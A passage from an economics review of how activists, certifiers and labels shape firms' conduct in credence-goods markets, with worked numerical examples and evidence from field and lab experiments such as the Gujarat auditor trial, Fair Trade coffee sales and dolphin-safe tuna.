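False accusations do most harm where buyers think well of firms. Suppose 150 of the 200 firms are clean, accuracy is 90%, and 20% of clean firms get bad news. Then 45 damaging firms and 30 clean ones get bad news, so two in five of the accused are innocent. Buyers sensibly discount part of every accusation, which also protects the guilty firms. A strategic firm then does slightly better by cheating occasionally. This is why the last row has a gap between 87% and 91% accuracy, where neither outcome is stable and firms choose at random. At 90% they still invest about 98% of the time.

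Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of an activist, since one that condemned every firm in an industry would have an accuracy of 100%.

### Whether prices can carry the message

When outside information is not very accurate, a firm might try to prove its good conduct by charging more. Mahenc and Volle study firms that set their own prices while an honest auditor, who can make mistakes, reports on their conduct.

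Suppose 100 buyers would pay between 0 and 6 extra for a clean product, spread evenly across that range, and the clean technology costs 2 more per unit. Competition keeps the price of the ordinary product at cost, so ordinary firms make no profit. If buyers could see how firms produce, a clean firm would charge 4 above the ordinary price, sell to a third of the buyers and make a profit of about 67.

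If buyers cannot see the technology and there is no auditor, a damaging firm can also charge 4 extra and pass for clean, earning 4 on every sale instead of 2. The clean firm could charge more, but any price that left it with customers would also leave an imitator with some. The only price that keeps imitators away is 6, at which nobody buys. A high price can work as a signal when a damaging firm gives up good profits by charging it, but here an imitator has no profits to give up. No firm can prove that it is clean, so none pays to become clean.

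Even an inaccurate auditor changes this. Mahenc and Volle define accuracy as the probability that the auditor learns a firm's true type, and assume that buyers mark down an imitator's product by the same percentage. With 20% accuracy, the keenest buyer would pay an imitator only 4.80 extra. A clean firm that charges 4.80 can still sell to 20 buyers and earn 56, while an imitator at that price sells nothing. Once accuracy reaches one third, the normal price of 4 is enough to keep imitators out, so the clean firm no longer has to give up sales to be believed.

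Mahenc and Volle ask why Volkswagen's prices revealed nothing about its diesel cars, even though a carmaker, unlike the French wine growers, can set its own prices. The need for an auditor may explain this.

The result depends heavily on how buyers use the auditor's report. Suppose that a report, like the news in Calveras and Ganuza's model, either exposes an imitator completely or misses it. If the auditor is 20% accurate, the imitator would escape detection four times in five and sell at the full price. Since it has nothing to lose, it would copy any price at which the clean firm had customers, and price would again fail as a signal. An inaccurate auditor can make the signal work only if its doubts always lower every buyer's opinion of the imitator slightly.

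Even with a working signal, not every firm goes clean. In Mahenc and Volle's 2019 version there are two firms, and if both are clean, price competition removes the profit that would have paid for the switch. If switching costs 20 in this example, either one firm goes clean and the other doesn't, or each goes clean with the same probability. That probability is 64% when accuracy is 20% and 70% when accuracy is one third, so better monitoring raises it only slightly. When accuracy exceeds about 38%, a clean firm may prefer to charge less and rely on the auditor's report. The price signal then survives only if the rival is not too likely to imitate it.

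Shoppers also cannot assume that a high price always signals good conduct. In *Price Dynamics for Credence Products*, a responsible firm entering a market with conventional rivals signals its conduct with low prices during a period of verification. It uses high prices only when it enters a market that no firm serves yet.

### When buyers know the industry but not the firm

The news discussed so far has concerned a single firm, but a scandal often damages a whole industry. *Do market forces erode moral actions?* (Baland and Ferroni, 2026), a University of Namur working paper, takes the extreme case in which buyers see only an industry's average conduct. It starts from Dewatripont and Tirole's 2024 result that competition does not affect how ethically a firm behaves, provided buyers can observe each firm's conduct.

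Suppose a firm chooses a level of good conduct *x*, which costs it *x*²/2 per unit sold, and buyers pay 2 extra per unit for each point of the industry's average conduct. A firm with no rivals sets the average by itself, so it chooses *x* = 2, which costs it 2 per unit and raises its price by 4. If there are two firms, an extra point from one raises the average by only half a point, and each chooses 1. If there are ten, each chooses 0.2, because it pays the full cost of its own good conduct but receives only a tenth of the resulting gain, while its rivals receive the rest.

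Competition does not weaken what a firm does on principle, since that never depended on buyers. A price cartel wouldn't solve the problem, because each member would still get only a tenth of the credit. Shared ownership would help. If each of the ten firms counted half of its rivals' profits as its own, it would invest 1.1 instead of 0.2.

Few industries are this opaque, but the model shows a weakness in campaigns against a whole industry. A report that one mill in three uses endangered forests may be correct, and may reduce what people buy, but it gives an individual mill almost no reason to change unless buyers know which mills do. Baland and Ferroni mention eco-labels and fair-trade labels as one remedy.

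### Sellers who profit from noise

A clean firm in Calveras and Ganuza's model wants buyers to be well informed, but its rivals have already competed their profits away. Two firms that compete closely may not want this. According to *On the use of labels in credence goods markets*, a label that reveals everything improves welfare but can reduce both firms' profits by intensifying competition. Even the better firm may then refuse to use it, in which case the law has to require it. An imperfect label can also do harm, even if it moves everyone's beliefs closer to the truth.

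*Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) examines when two sellers would be better off with an unreliable certificate. In its example, two thirds of sellers have a product worth 3 and the rest have one worth 1. Good sellers pay for a test and publish the result if it is favourable. The seller that looks better earns the difference between what buyers would pay for the two products, and the other earns nothing.

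With a perfect test, the two sellers look different only if one is good and the other isn't, and each earns 0.44 on average before the fee. If the test instead gives the true result half the time and a random one otherwise, two good sellers can get different results, much as an excellent Airbnb host can lose the site's "Superhost" badge over one emergency cancellation. The chance that a given seller is certified when the other isn't rises from 22% to 25%. But an uncertified product may now be a good one, so the difference between what buyers would pay for certified and uncertified products shrinks from 2 to 1.5, and average profit before the fee falls to 0.37.

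The sellers gain from noise only if buyers especially dislike disappointment. Such buyers will pay less for the uncertified product because it might turn out to be bad. In the example, this widens the difference to about 1.9 and raises average profit to 0.46, slightly more than with a perfect test.

Shapiro and Vu then ran a market game with 152 students in Vietnam. In each round, two sellers with products of random quality could buy a certificate, and two buyers chose between them. The table gives average profits per round, after sellers had paid for their certificates.

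| | Sellers, quality 50–100 | Buyers, quality 50–100 | Sellers, quality 80–100 | Buyers, quality 80–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificates | 48.8 | 9.5 | 49.2 | 39.3 |
| Accurate certificates | 42.6 | 16.8 | 45.8 | 36.2 |
| Noisy certificates | 44.8 | 4.5 | 64.1 | 15.3 |

Noise helped sellers most when their products were nearly alike, because it created differences they could charge for. Buyers did worse with noisy certificates than with none. In the 80–100 market, sellers' profits were much higher with noisy certificates than with accurate ones. The difference was statistically significant, but only 32 students took part in those two versions of the game. In the 50–100 market, sellers' profits were about the same with either kind.

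Sellers in the game could not improve their products, and buyers learned the true quality after every round, unlike buyers of credence goods. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether noise discourages investment. It is more relevant to who will ask for better information. If sellers of similar products can earn more from a vague certificate than from a precise one, a certifier that depends on them for income will be under little pressure to become more accurate.

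## Does it matter who does the certifying?

A certifier decides how well a firm must behave to earn the label and how much buyers learn about the firms that earn it. Campaign groups, industry associations, governments and companies that sell certificates want different things from a label, so they make these decisions differently even for the same product.

### A company that sells certificates

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that a certifier that cares only about profit and has no competitors would tell buyers just whether quality is above some minimal standard, yet could keep a large share of the gains from trade.

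Suppose 100 sellers each know what their own product is worth to buyers. The values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and each product costs 2 to supply. Selling the 80 products worth at least 2 creates a total gain of 320. The certifier offers a certificate to any of these products and charges 4. Certified products are worth 6 on average, so buyers pay 6. Each of the 80 sellers covers the cost of 2 and the fee of 4 and keeps nothing, while the certifier earns the whole 320. Sellers still pay the fee because buyers assume that an uncertified product is worth less than 2 and won't offer enough to cover its cost.

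Buyers are not cheated on average, but they cannot tell a product worth 3 from one worth 9, and the certifier has no reason to help them tell the difference. If it published exact values and still charged 4, only sellers with products worth at least 6 would pay. It would sell 40 certificates and earn 160, the most it can earn by publishing exact values at a single price.

Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, trace this vagueness to the flat fee. A certifier that could charge 7 for a certificate showing a value of 9, and 1 for one showing a value of 3, could publish everything and still collect 320. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, American reformers proposed flat, upfront fees for credit rating agencies, because an agency that earns more from a better rating has a reason to inflate it. Pollrich and Strausz conclude that such a rule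 would leave trade and the certifier's profit unchanged and make the market less transparent. But their model leaves out grade inflation, which the reformers wanted to stop.

Competition can make certifiers more informative, and Lizzeri shows that it can lead them to reveal everything. In the example, a rival could charge 1 for an exact grade and attract every seller whose product is worth more than 3.

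The sellers in this example cannot change their products. If they could, a certificate with a minimal standard would give them no reason to exceed it. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that the certifier would then have to reveal something, because otherwise sellers would not invest in quality at all. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that when sellers choose their quality, a certifier raises it, but not to the level they would choose if buyers could observe it.

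The results also change if sellers don't know their own quality, as Staples did not know which forests its paper came from. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models a seller who buys a test to find out and can hide a bad result. A profit-seeking certifier then chooses a precise test with a high fee, and only some sellers buy it. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) likewise finds that a monopoly certifier sets a higher standard than sellers would choose for themselves and tests fewer sellers.

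A regulator that wants buyers to know as much as possible may therefore prefer a cruder test that more sellers will take. Asseyer and Weksler give two American examples. Credit rating agencies use about 20 grades, but only about half of municipal bonds have a rating. The government's Energy Star label for efficient appliances has only three possible results, and it covers 96% of the dishwasher market. A pass-or-fail label therefore doesn't show that the certifier is seeking profit. *Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, contrasts Energy Star with the EnergyGuide label, which can give exact figures because manufacturers must use it.

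### A campaign group or the state

Bottega and De Freitas (2009), in *Public, Private and Nonprofit Regulation for Environmental Quality*, compare three ways of raising the quality of a monopolist's product: a voluntary label from an NGO, a voluntary label from a for-profit certifier, and a minimum standard imposed by the state. They find that the state has less reason to intervene when a private certifier is present, and even less when the certifier can advertise its label.

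In an invented example, a firm can choose any level of clean production, *x*, at a cost of *x*² per unit. Buyers will pay 4 more per unit for each certified point of *x*, and nothing extra for uncertified claims. The firm gains 4*x* − *x*² per unit from a label, so it will accept any standard up to 4. Each point of *x* also reduces harm to people outside the market.

The for-profit certifier wants to charge as much as it can, so it sets the standard at 2, where the gain is largest, and takes nearly all of that gain of 4 as its fee. The NGO charges nothing and wants production to be as clean as possible, so it sets the standard at 4, the highest the firm will accept. The state wants the largest total gain for buyers, the firm and outsiders. The table shows that total per unit, which is zero without certification.

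| Harm to outsiders that each point prevents | For-profit certifier (standard of 2) | NGO (standard of 4) | Best state standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6.25 (standard of 2.5) |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9 (standard of 3) |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 12.25 (standard of 3.5) |

In the middle row, the state could add 9 without a certifier but only 1 with one. If inspecting the firm costs the state more than 1 per unit, it should leave the job to the certifier. The for-profit certifier is better when outsiders suffer little, and the NGO when they suffer a lot. Van 't Veld and Kotchen similarly find, in *Green Clubs*, that a government may prefer to leave the sponsorship of voluntary programmes to industry when the public benefits are small, and to environmentalists when they are large.

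The NGO in the example would like a standard above 4, but the firm would refuse it. Sharma and Rastogi (2023), in *Strategic Environmental Corporate Social Responsibility (ECSR) Certification and Endogenous Market Structure*, find the same limit with two competing firms. Their NGO weighs buyers' gains against pollution, and its preferred standard is always too expensive for the firms, so it settles for a lower one. When one firm sets its price and the other sets the quantity it sells, the NGO also has to choose between a stricter standard that only the price-setting firm will accept and a weaker one that both will accept. A campaign group may be tempted to overstate the harm, but if it certifies firms, it has to moderate its demands in a way that a group that only criticises them does not.

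The state can exceed the limit because it can make a standard compulsory. It can also punish false claims instead of relying on certificates. In *On Fraud and Certification of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Arguedas and Blanco (2014) model firms that choose whether to produce responsibly, whether to claim that they do, and whether to pay for certification. If fines for false claims are low, buyers ignore uncertified claims, so responsible firms pay for certificates and nobody gains by lying. If fines are high, nobody lies, so buyers believe uncertified claims and certificates are unnecessary. Only intermediate fines lead some firms to lie. Welfare rises with the expected fine, so a large penalty does little if the state rarely discovers what happened in a distant factory.

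The state is not always neutral either. Sheldon argues that economists have paid too little attention to who decides which qualities deserve a label. He cites a 2015 complaint by Teicholz that the expert committee behind the American dietary guidelines overlooked evidence on saturated fat and that some of its members had potential conflicts of interest. If the advice to eat less fat is wrong, even an accurate low-fat label does little to help buyers.

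### A club run by the firms

Firms often set up their own certifying organisation. In the economist David Baron's 2011 theory of such organisations, some buyers will pay more for a credence attribute, meaning a quality they cannot observe, and campaign groups also press firms to supply it. The organisation sets a standard, and its members compete for customers while meeting it. Baron finds that larger organisations set lower standards and that social pressure raises standards.

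The example above shows how this might happen. Buyers still pay 4 more for each point of certified clean production, but clean production now costs *x*² per unit for the most efficient firm, 2*x*² for a typical firm and 4*x*² for the least efficient. The most efficient firm will accept a standard of up to 4, the typical firm up to 2, and the least efficient up to 1. An association that wants the whole industry as members therefore has to set its standard at 1.

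If activists criticise every firm outside the association, and this costs each of them 3 per unit in lost sales, the least efficient firm will now accept a standard of 1.5. It earns 6 from buyers, avoids a loss of 3 and pays 9 for cleaner production. If the criticism cost it 8 per unit, it would accept a standard of 2. The activists raise the standard without belonging to the association or certifying anything.

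Industry labels sometimes start as a response to stricter ones. *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014) describes how a coalition of industry groups attacked LEED, the nonprofit US Green Building Council's standard for environmentally friendly buildings, because it restricts the use of certain plastics and forest products. The coalition promotes a weaker standard called Green Globes. A buyer who sees either label on a building has to know who runs the label to judge how much the approval means.

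### When firms choose and pay their auditors

A strict standard achieves little if the person checking compliance has a reason to be lenient. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants and published the results in 2013.

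The researchers assigned about half the plants at random to a new system with four parts (Isman, 2024, *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*). They assigned auditors to plants at random, auditors received a flat fee whatever they found, a separate agency measured some of the plants again to check the reports, and auditors' pay later depended on their accuracy. The fee came from a central fund, so a plant could no longer reward a friendly auditor or drop a strict one.

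Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average.

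The experiment made the four changes together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants and how much from the repeat measurements. The plants were also responding to a regulator that could punish them, and they had no right to refuse the audit, whereas a firm with a voluntary label can leave if the auditors become stricter.

Isman studies this problem with data on all the forests that the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certified between 2015 and 2019. The FSC owns a label for sustainable wood that covers roughly a tenth of the world's wood production. It writes the rules, but forest managers choose which of several competing companies inspects their forest. Every company awards the same label, so buyers cannot see which one did the inspection. Isman estimates, from the violations that the companies reported in their yearly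 audits, that some are considerably stricter than others and that forest managers will pay substantially more for a lenient one.

The FSC can have the most lenient certifying companies suspended. Isman's simulations suggest that this would improve the forests that stay certified but drive others out of the scheme, so overall quality first rises and then falls as the minimum strictness increases. Suppose uncertified forests score 2 for sustainability, and 60 out of 100 forests join when inspectors require a score of 4. The average over all 100 forests is 3.2. If inspectors require a 6 and 50 forests join, the average rises to 4. If they require a 9 and only 20 join, it drops to 3.4.

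In 2014 the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) tightened a rule to require certified forests to preserve at least 80% of their intact, undisturbed areas. Isman and co-authors find that Russian logging concessions with intact forest then became less likely than others to get or keep the FSC label. They also find signs that the rule helped preserve intact forest in concessions that kept the label, but no sign that it reduced tree cover loss there, so they could not explain the improvement.

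### When a campaign group takes the firms' money

Campaign groups usually don't charge firms for approval, but some accept donations from the firms they work with. *Essays on Environmental NGOs and Clean Technologies Adoption* (Urban, 2021) gives examples. Coca-Cola donated $2 million to a World Wildlife Fund (WWF) project to protect polar bears' habitat while WWF was advising the company on its environmental performance. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, took more than $25 million from the gas industry for its campaign against coal, and did not disclose the source until the press found out. Greenpeace works with companies but refuses their donations.

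In Urban's model, an honest NGO wants only to help the environment. It knows of a clean technology that two competing firms lack, and it can certify any firm that adopts it. It also has a separate project to pay for, such as saving a rare species. If it offers the technology to both firms, neither gains an advantage, so neither may be willing to fund the project. If it offers the technology to just one, that firm wins customers from its rival and can use some of the extra profit to pay for the project. The rival stays dirty, even though it would have been willing to adopt the technology too.

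Suppose the project would do 50 units of good, and each product from the dirty firm does 1.5 units of harm. If 40 people still buy from the dirty firm, the harm is 60, so the NGO gives up the project and offers the technology to both firms. If buyers care more about the environment and only 30 still buy from the dirty firm, the harm is 45, so the NGO takes the donation for the project and leaves that firm dirty. Urban finds that greater concern among buyers can make the market dirtier in this way.

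Donations can also help. If the clean technology is too expensive for any firm to adopt on its own, donating to a popular project can attract enough customers to pay for both the donation and the technology. In Urban's model, the NGO's certificates are always true, but its funding affects which firms it helps. Buyers therefore could not detect this influence by checking whether a certified firm was clean. Anyone judging a group that endorses or grades companies, including AI developers, needs to know who funds it as well as whether its findings are accurate.

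The dispute over the Marine Stewardship Council is about whether its certificates are accurate. WWF and the consumer-goods company Unilever set up the council in 1997 to certify sustainable fishing. A fishery pays an independent company to assess it against the council's standard, and sellers pay the council a royalty for using its blue label. Most of the council's income comes from these royalties, so it earns more when more fish qualifies.

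In 2012 Rainer Froese and Alexander Proelss reported that 31% of the council's certified stocks with enough data were both overfished and still being fished too heavily. In 2013 Claire Christian and colleagues reviewed outside groups' 19 formal objections to the council's certifications and found that only one had stopped a fishery from getting the label. They concluded that the standard was too lenient and left the assessors too much discretion.

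The council answers the criticism about money by saying that independent companies assess and certify the fisheries, so it receives no payment for certification. A group of scientists, including some council staff, answered the criticism about overfishing by saying that Froese and Proelss had used the wrong test. Their test counted a stock as overfished if it was smaller than the size that gives the largest sustainable catch. Fisheries agencies usually set the limit lower, because even a well-managed stock rises and falls around that size.

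The reply about money is only partly convincing. Keeping assessment separate stops the council from selling verdicts directly, but the council still writes the standard, and its royalties grow if the standard is easy to meet. The assessors also depend on the fisheries for their fees, as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants. The reply about overfishing is stronger, since much of the disagreement is about where to set a limit. Of the 19 objections, 18 failed, which could mean that the process favours fisheries or that most of the objections were weak.

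### Who checks the checkers

Many label owners and governments use accreditation bodies, which inspect and license certifiers. The Marine Stewardship Council, for example, appointed Assurance Services International as its only accreditation body. Isman models when such a body makes certifiers more honest.

A certifier inspects a new supplier each year. Buyers value a good product at 100 and a bad one at nothing. Good production costs the supplier 25, and a proper inspection costs the certifier 25. An honest certifier can charge enough to keep the remaining 50. A dishonest one sells a false certificate, so neither party spends anything and the certifier keeps 100. Buyers have a one-in-ten chance each year of discovering the fraud, after which they never trust the certifier again.

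Cheating brings in an extra 50 now and puts a tenth of all future profit at risk, so the certifier stays honest only if its future business is worth at least 500, or ten years of honest profit. Certifiers that expect to leave the market soon, or that value quick profits, will cheat.

An accreditation body makes the certifier spend money on proper inspections whether it cheats or not. Suppose it can enforce the full inspection spending of 25 and charges a fee of 15.6 to cover its own costs. Cheating now saves only the supplier's 25. Honest profit falls to 34.4 a year, and the certifier stays honest if its future business is worth at least 250, or about 7.3 years of profit. The fee offsets some of the benefit of accreditation, because a certifier that earns less from honesty has less to lose by cheating. At a fee of 25, the certifier would need to value its future business at ten years of profit,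 the same as without accreditation.

Accreditation also fails if neither buyers nor the law require it. If buyers know how good each accreditation body is, even a profit-seeking one will reduce fraud wherever a public-spirited one could. That no longer holds if buyers trust accreditation from any body, and Isman concludes that accreditation bodies should not be profit-seeking companies. Isman cites a 2019 study by Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral that fits this conclusion. It found widespread fake certificates for a common quality-management standard in China, mainly from certifiers accredited by private bodies without international recognition.

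Isman's own evidence that accreditation helps is weaker. In 2011, foreign accreditation bodies reviewed and recognised Uruguay's accreditation body. The share of Uruguayan firms with an internationally recognised certificate then rose by about 3 percentage points, while the share in Nicaragua, whose accreditation body had no such recognition, fell by 18 points. Almost all of Uruguay's 21-point gain relative to Nicaragua therefore comes from the fall in Nicaragua. Isman calls the result only suggestive.

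The model assumes that buyers abandon a certifier once they learn of a fraud, but real buyers may not. Critics accused the German testing company TÜV Rheinland of misreporting the safety of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed garment factories and collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. The same year, a French trial court held the company liable over its certification of breast implants that had ruptured. The company's revenue kept growing in the following years.

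Isman attributes the chance of exposure to public agencies, campaign groups, journalists and researchers. It does not depend on the accreditation body. If the work of these groups raised that chance from one in ten to one in five, an unaccredited certifier would stay honest as long as its future business was worth five years of profit. In this example, the increase does more to keep certifiers honest than the accreditation body does. An activist group can therefore improve a label it does not run by sometimes exposing a false certificate, provided buyers stop trusting the certifier that issued it.

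## Do buyers act on what outside groups tell them?

In the 100-buyer example, an activist who tosses a coin to choose a target can keep both firms clean only if a bad report drives away at least 34 of a firm's 50 customers. All the models depend on a number like this, and it cannot be derived from theory. A real buyer may believe a report and still pick the cheaper product.

### What people say they will pay

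Most people say in surveys that they would pay more for certified goods. In a 1999 American poll, 76% said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment certified as not made in a sweatshop. In 2006, more than three quarters of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay a dollar or more. Fair Trade, a label run by nonprofit groups, guarantees farmers in poorer countries a minimum price plus a premium, and prohibits forced and child labour.

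Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) compare these answers with sales in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*. Americans spent about $1.4 billion on Fair Trade goods in 2011, less than $5 per person, and Fair Trade coffee had a little over 3% of the retail coffee market.

Part of the gap between what people say they buy and what they do buy is probably due to their wanting to give an interviewer the respectable answer. But shoppers also cannot choose a label they have never noticed, and in 2007 only 23% of American consumers recognised the Fair Trade logo. Total sales don't show whether shoppers didn't care about the label or didn't know about it. An experiment in a shop can do better, because the researchers control what shoppers see.

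### Fair Trade coffee in 26 stores

Hainmueller and colleagues ran an experiment in 2008 and 2009 with a large American grocery chain, in 26 stores in New England. Shoppers scooped coffee beans from bulk bins, and two of the coffees were Fair Trade. The researchers put a Fair Trade label on these two coffees for four weeks, and removed every other mention of Fair Trade from the bins. For another four weeks they used a placebo label of the same size and colour that carried only the supplier's brand name. Half the stores began with the real label and half with the placebo. The placebo was meant to separate the effect of the Fair Trade label from the novelty of a sticker.

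The Fair Trade label raised sales of two coffees by about 10%. The estimate was 13% for a blend at $10.99 a pound and 8% for a French roast at $11.99, though the 8% figure is less certain.

A 10% gain in sales covers the cost of some kinds of good conduct but not others. In the 100-buyer example, a firm with 50 customers needed at least 25 more to make going clean worthwhile, and a 10% gain would bring it five. Fair Trade costs much less. The premium to farmers was 20 cents a pound over the market price, under 2% of what the shopper paid. If sales rose 10%, a seller who earned at least $2.20 a pound before the premium could pay it without losing any profit. The chain had been charging the same for its Fair Trade coffees as for similar ones.

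That calculation assumes the extra sales are all new to the seller. If so, total sales of bulk coffee would have risen by about 1.8%. They rose by 1.6%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no rise, and sales of the unlabelled coffee most like the French roast fell by 9%.

In a separate eight-week test, Hainmueller and colleagues raised the price of both coffees by a dollar in half the stores at a time, with a label that linked the higher price to Fair Trade. Sales of the French roast held steady. Sales of the cheaper blend fell by 30%, and many of its buyers seem to have moved to the only other coffee that still cost $10.99.

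The finding that sales held steady is imprecise, since the data fit anything from a 13% fall to an 18% rise. Even a 13% fall would be mild, though, because the chain's earlier sales records suggest that an 8% price increase would normally have cut sales by about a third. Those records come from one-week discounts, when people may stock up, so the comparison probably overstates the label's effect a little. For the cheaper blend, the label made almost no difference to how strongly buyers reacted to price.

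Some shoppers did pay the extra dollar, so the people who told interviewers they would were not all exaggerating. In these stores, the shoppers who paid it bought more coffee than those who refused. But the chain charged relatively high prices and had a reputation for supporting organic farming and social causes, and 90% of the shoppers researchers questioned there could say what the Fair Trade label meant. The label would probably have less effect where three quarters of shoppers had never seen it. The tests also took place in a deep recession, which may have made people more careful with money.

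Evidence on Fair Trade labels also doesn't show how buyers respond to bad news. The labels give buyers good news about a product, and a warning on a competing product could have a larger or smaller effect.

Other store tests provide similar evidence, but it is weaker or less general. In *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, Hiscox and Smyth labelled goods in a New York shop as coming from workplaces with fair labour standards. Sales of the labelled brands rose by around 10%, and by 16 to 33% when the shop also raised their prices by 10 to 20%. A higher price would not normally increase demand, so shoppers may have read it as a sign of quality, or something else may have changed at the same time. Hainmueller and colleagues argue that the design cannot separate the label's effect from such influences. In *Buying Green*, Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015) tested labels with the clothing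 company Gap in 419 ordinary stores and 155 outlets. Labels about a programme to reduce water pollution from laundering jeans substantially raised sales among female shoppers.

### Tuna after the dolphin video

Canned tuna comes closer to the activist models than the coffee experiment, which lasted weeks and involved no accusations against the growers. In the eastern Pacific, dolphins often swim above large yellowfin tuna, so boats surrounded the dolphins with nets to catch the fish below. In the late 1980s Sam LaBudde of the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, filmed dolphins dying in the nets. Television stations across the United States showed the video, and campaigners called for a boycott. In April 1990 the three largest canners announced that they would sell only dolphin-safe tuna and label it.

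Teisl, Roe and Hicks (2002), in *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?*, tracked the effects in monthly checkout data from 3,000 American supermarkets from April 1988 to December 1995. They estimated how households divided their spending among canned tuna, other canned seafood, luncheon meat and canned red meat, controlling for prices, advertising, season, news coverage and long-term trends.

Tuna's share of this spending fell by about 0.7 percentage points in the three months after the video. The label raised it by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the version of the model. The paper's other estimates imply that tuna had about 19% of the spending, so the label added 4 or 5% to tuna sales. The gain built up over roughly 18 months. Teisl and colleagues suggest that some people were slow to notice the label and others were slow to believe it. Two earlier studies, with only 30 months of data after the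 labelling, had found no significant effect.

Teisl and colleagues used the same estimates to calculate what the label was worth to people who bought tuna. The national total was $6 million to $15 million a year, or 6 to 16 cents per household. This is probably too low, because it leaves out people who cared about dolphins but did not buy tuna, and because the method tends to underestimate the value. Even so, the sum is very small compared with the attention the campaign received, and the canners had changed their policy before buyers saw any of this gain.

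All the big canners switched together, so there was no unlabelled tuna on the shelves for comparison. Congress also passed a law on dolphin-safe labels in 1990, and the canners' announcement was news. Teisl and colleagues acknowledge that people might have gone back to tuna after the announcement even if no can had carried a label. However, once boats stopped chasing dolphins, the fish they caught were smaller and worse for canning, which should have reduced sales.

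Tuna sales data cannot show that shoppers saved the dolphins. The American tuna fleet killed more than 100,000 dolphins a year in the 1960s and early 1970s, but legal limits and observers on the boats had reduced the deaths well before the dolphin-safe label existed. The observers later made the label credible by checking whether a boat had used dolphins to find its catch. The USDA Economic Research Service concludes that labelling alone may not be enough to reach an environmental goal, though it may be the next best choice when banning imports would start a trade dispute.

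### Campaigns against one company

Buyers sometimes react strongly to activist campaigns. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage platform. According to Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2015), sales at Shell's German filling stations fell by as much as 40%, and the company gave in after two months.

In the 100-buyer example, 40% of a firm's 50 customers would be 20, too few for the coin-tossing activist but enough for one that checks both firms. But the 40% was a peak in one country, and fuel is unusually easy to buy elsewhere. Activists had also occupied the platform while politicians attacked the company in public, so the figure reflects the whole campaign, not only buyers' response to a piece of information.

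Other boycotts achieved less. Activist groups boycotted Nestlé for years in the 1980s and 1990s over its marketing of infant formula without getting any credible voluntary change, and some governments eventually acted instead. A boycott can fail because few buyers join or because the company decides to bear the loss, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Egorov and Harstad treat a boycott as a contest of endurance. Boycotters go without a product they like or accept a worse substitute, the firm loses sales, and each side hopes the other will give up first. On that view, a sharp fall in sales pressures a company only if it expects the fall to last.

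### Paying to spare a stranger

It is hard to know what buyers in a shop believe, but a laboratory market removes that uncertainty. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) describes one in which people could trade a harmful product or pay for a harmless one. An earlier draft (Bartling and Weber, 2013) covers the Swiss part of the work.

Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders, who started every round with 100 units of experimental money and played 24 rounds. A product was worth 50 to a buyer. The seller could make a version that cost nothing but took 60 from a bystander when sold, or spend 10 to make a version that harmed nobody. Buyers saw the version and price of every offer. If people cared only about their own earnings, they would trade only the harmful version.

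The harmless version made up about 45% of trades, and its share did not decline with experience. (In a later University of Zurich interview, Bartling put the share at about 50%.) The harmless version sold for more than the harmful one, but the difference did not cover its extra cost of 10, so sellers paid part of that cost themselves. Adding sellers lowered prices without reducing the harmless share. When buyers had to look up which product was which, the share fell only slightly, even if they had to pay a little to do so.

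This result gives some support to the idea that information can change what buyers do. But in roughly half the trades, a stranger still lost 60 so that the traders could save 10 or less. Some sellers also behaved better than profit alone would suggest, whereas firms in the activist models are assumed to care only about profit. And no one in this market had reason to doubt the information.

Buyers' income also matters. Bartling, Valero and Weber varied it in the same kind of market and found that richer buyers made a larger share of responsible purchases. The coffee experiment found no clear difference between stores in richer and poorer areas, but its income figures were for postal areas rather than individual shoppers.

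### Whose word buyers act on

*Signaling Corporate Social Responsibility* (Etilé and Teyssier 2012) reintroduces the question of trust. In each of its 22 sessions in Paris, eight sellers and twelve buyers traded for 20 rounds. Making a unit cost at least 20, and anything a seller chose to spend beyond that went to a real charity. Buyers had to buy at least four units a round and never learned how much a seller had given, so the donation was a credence attribute.

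The sessions differed in whether and how sellers could tell buyers about their donations. In some, buyers saw only prices. In others, sellers who gave at least 5 per unit could use a certified label. In the rest, any seller could claim to give 5, but there was a one-in-three chance that a warning would appear beside a false claim, as if an activist had caught the seller. In one version of these markets, buyers could also recognise sellers from round to round, so a seller had a reputation to lose.

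| What buyers saw besides the price | Share of goods sold with a label or claim | Average donation per unit sold | Sellers' profits compared with no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.39 | – |
| Certified label | 28% | 1.50 | −5% |
| Sellers' own claims, some exposed | 93% | 0.57 | +8% |
| The same, with recognisable sellers | 65% | 0.43 | −4% |

Only the certified label clearly increased donations. Labelled goods sold for 27.4 on average and unlabelled goods for 21.3, and each labelled unit raised 5.18 for the charities, compared with 0.05 for an unlabelled one. Buyers chose the labelled product in more than a quarter of purchases, although it cost about 6 more and the only extra benefit to them was knowing they had given. People who had been generous in an earlier giving task bought many more certified goods. When sellers made their own claims, nearly all made the same one, so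 generous buyers had little chance to act on their generosity.

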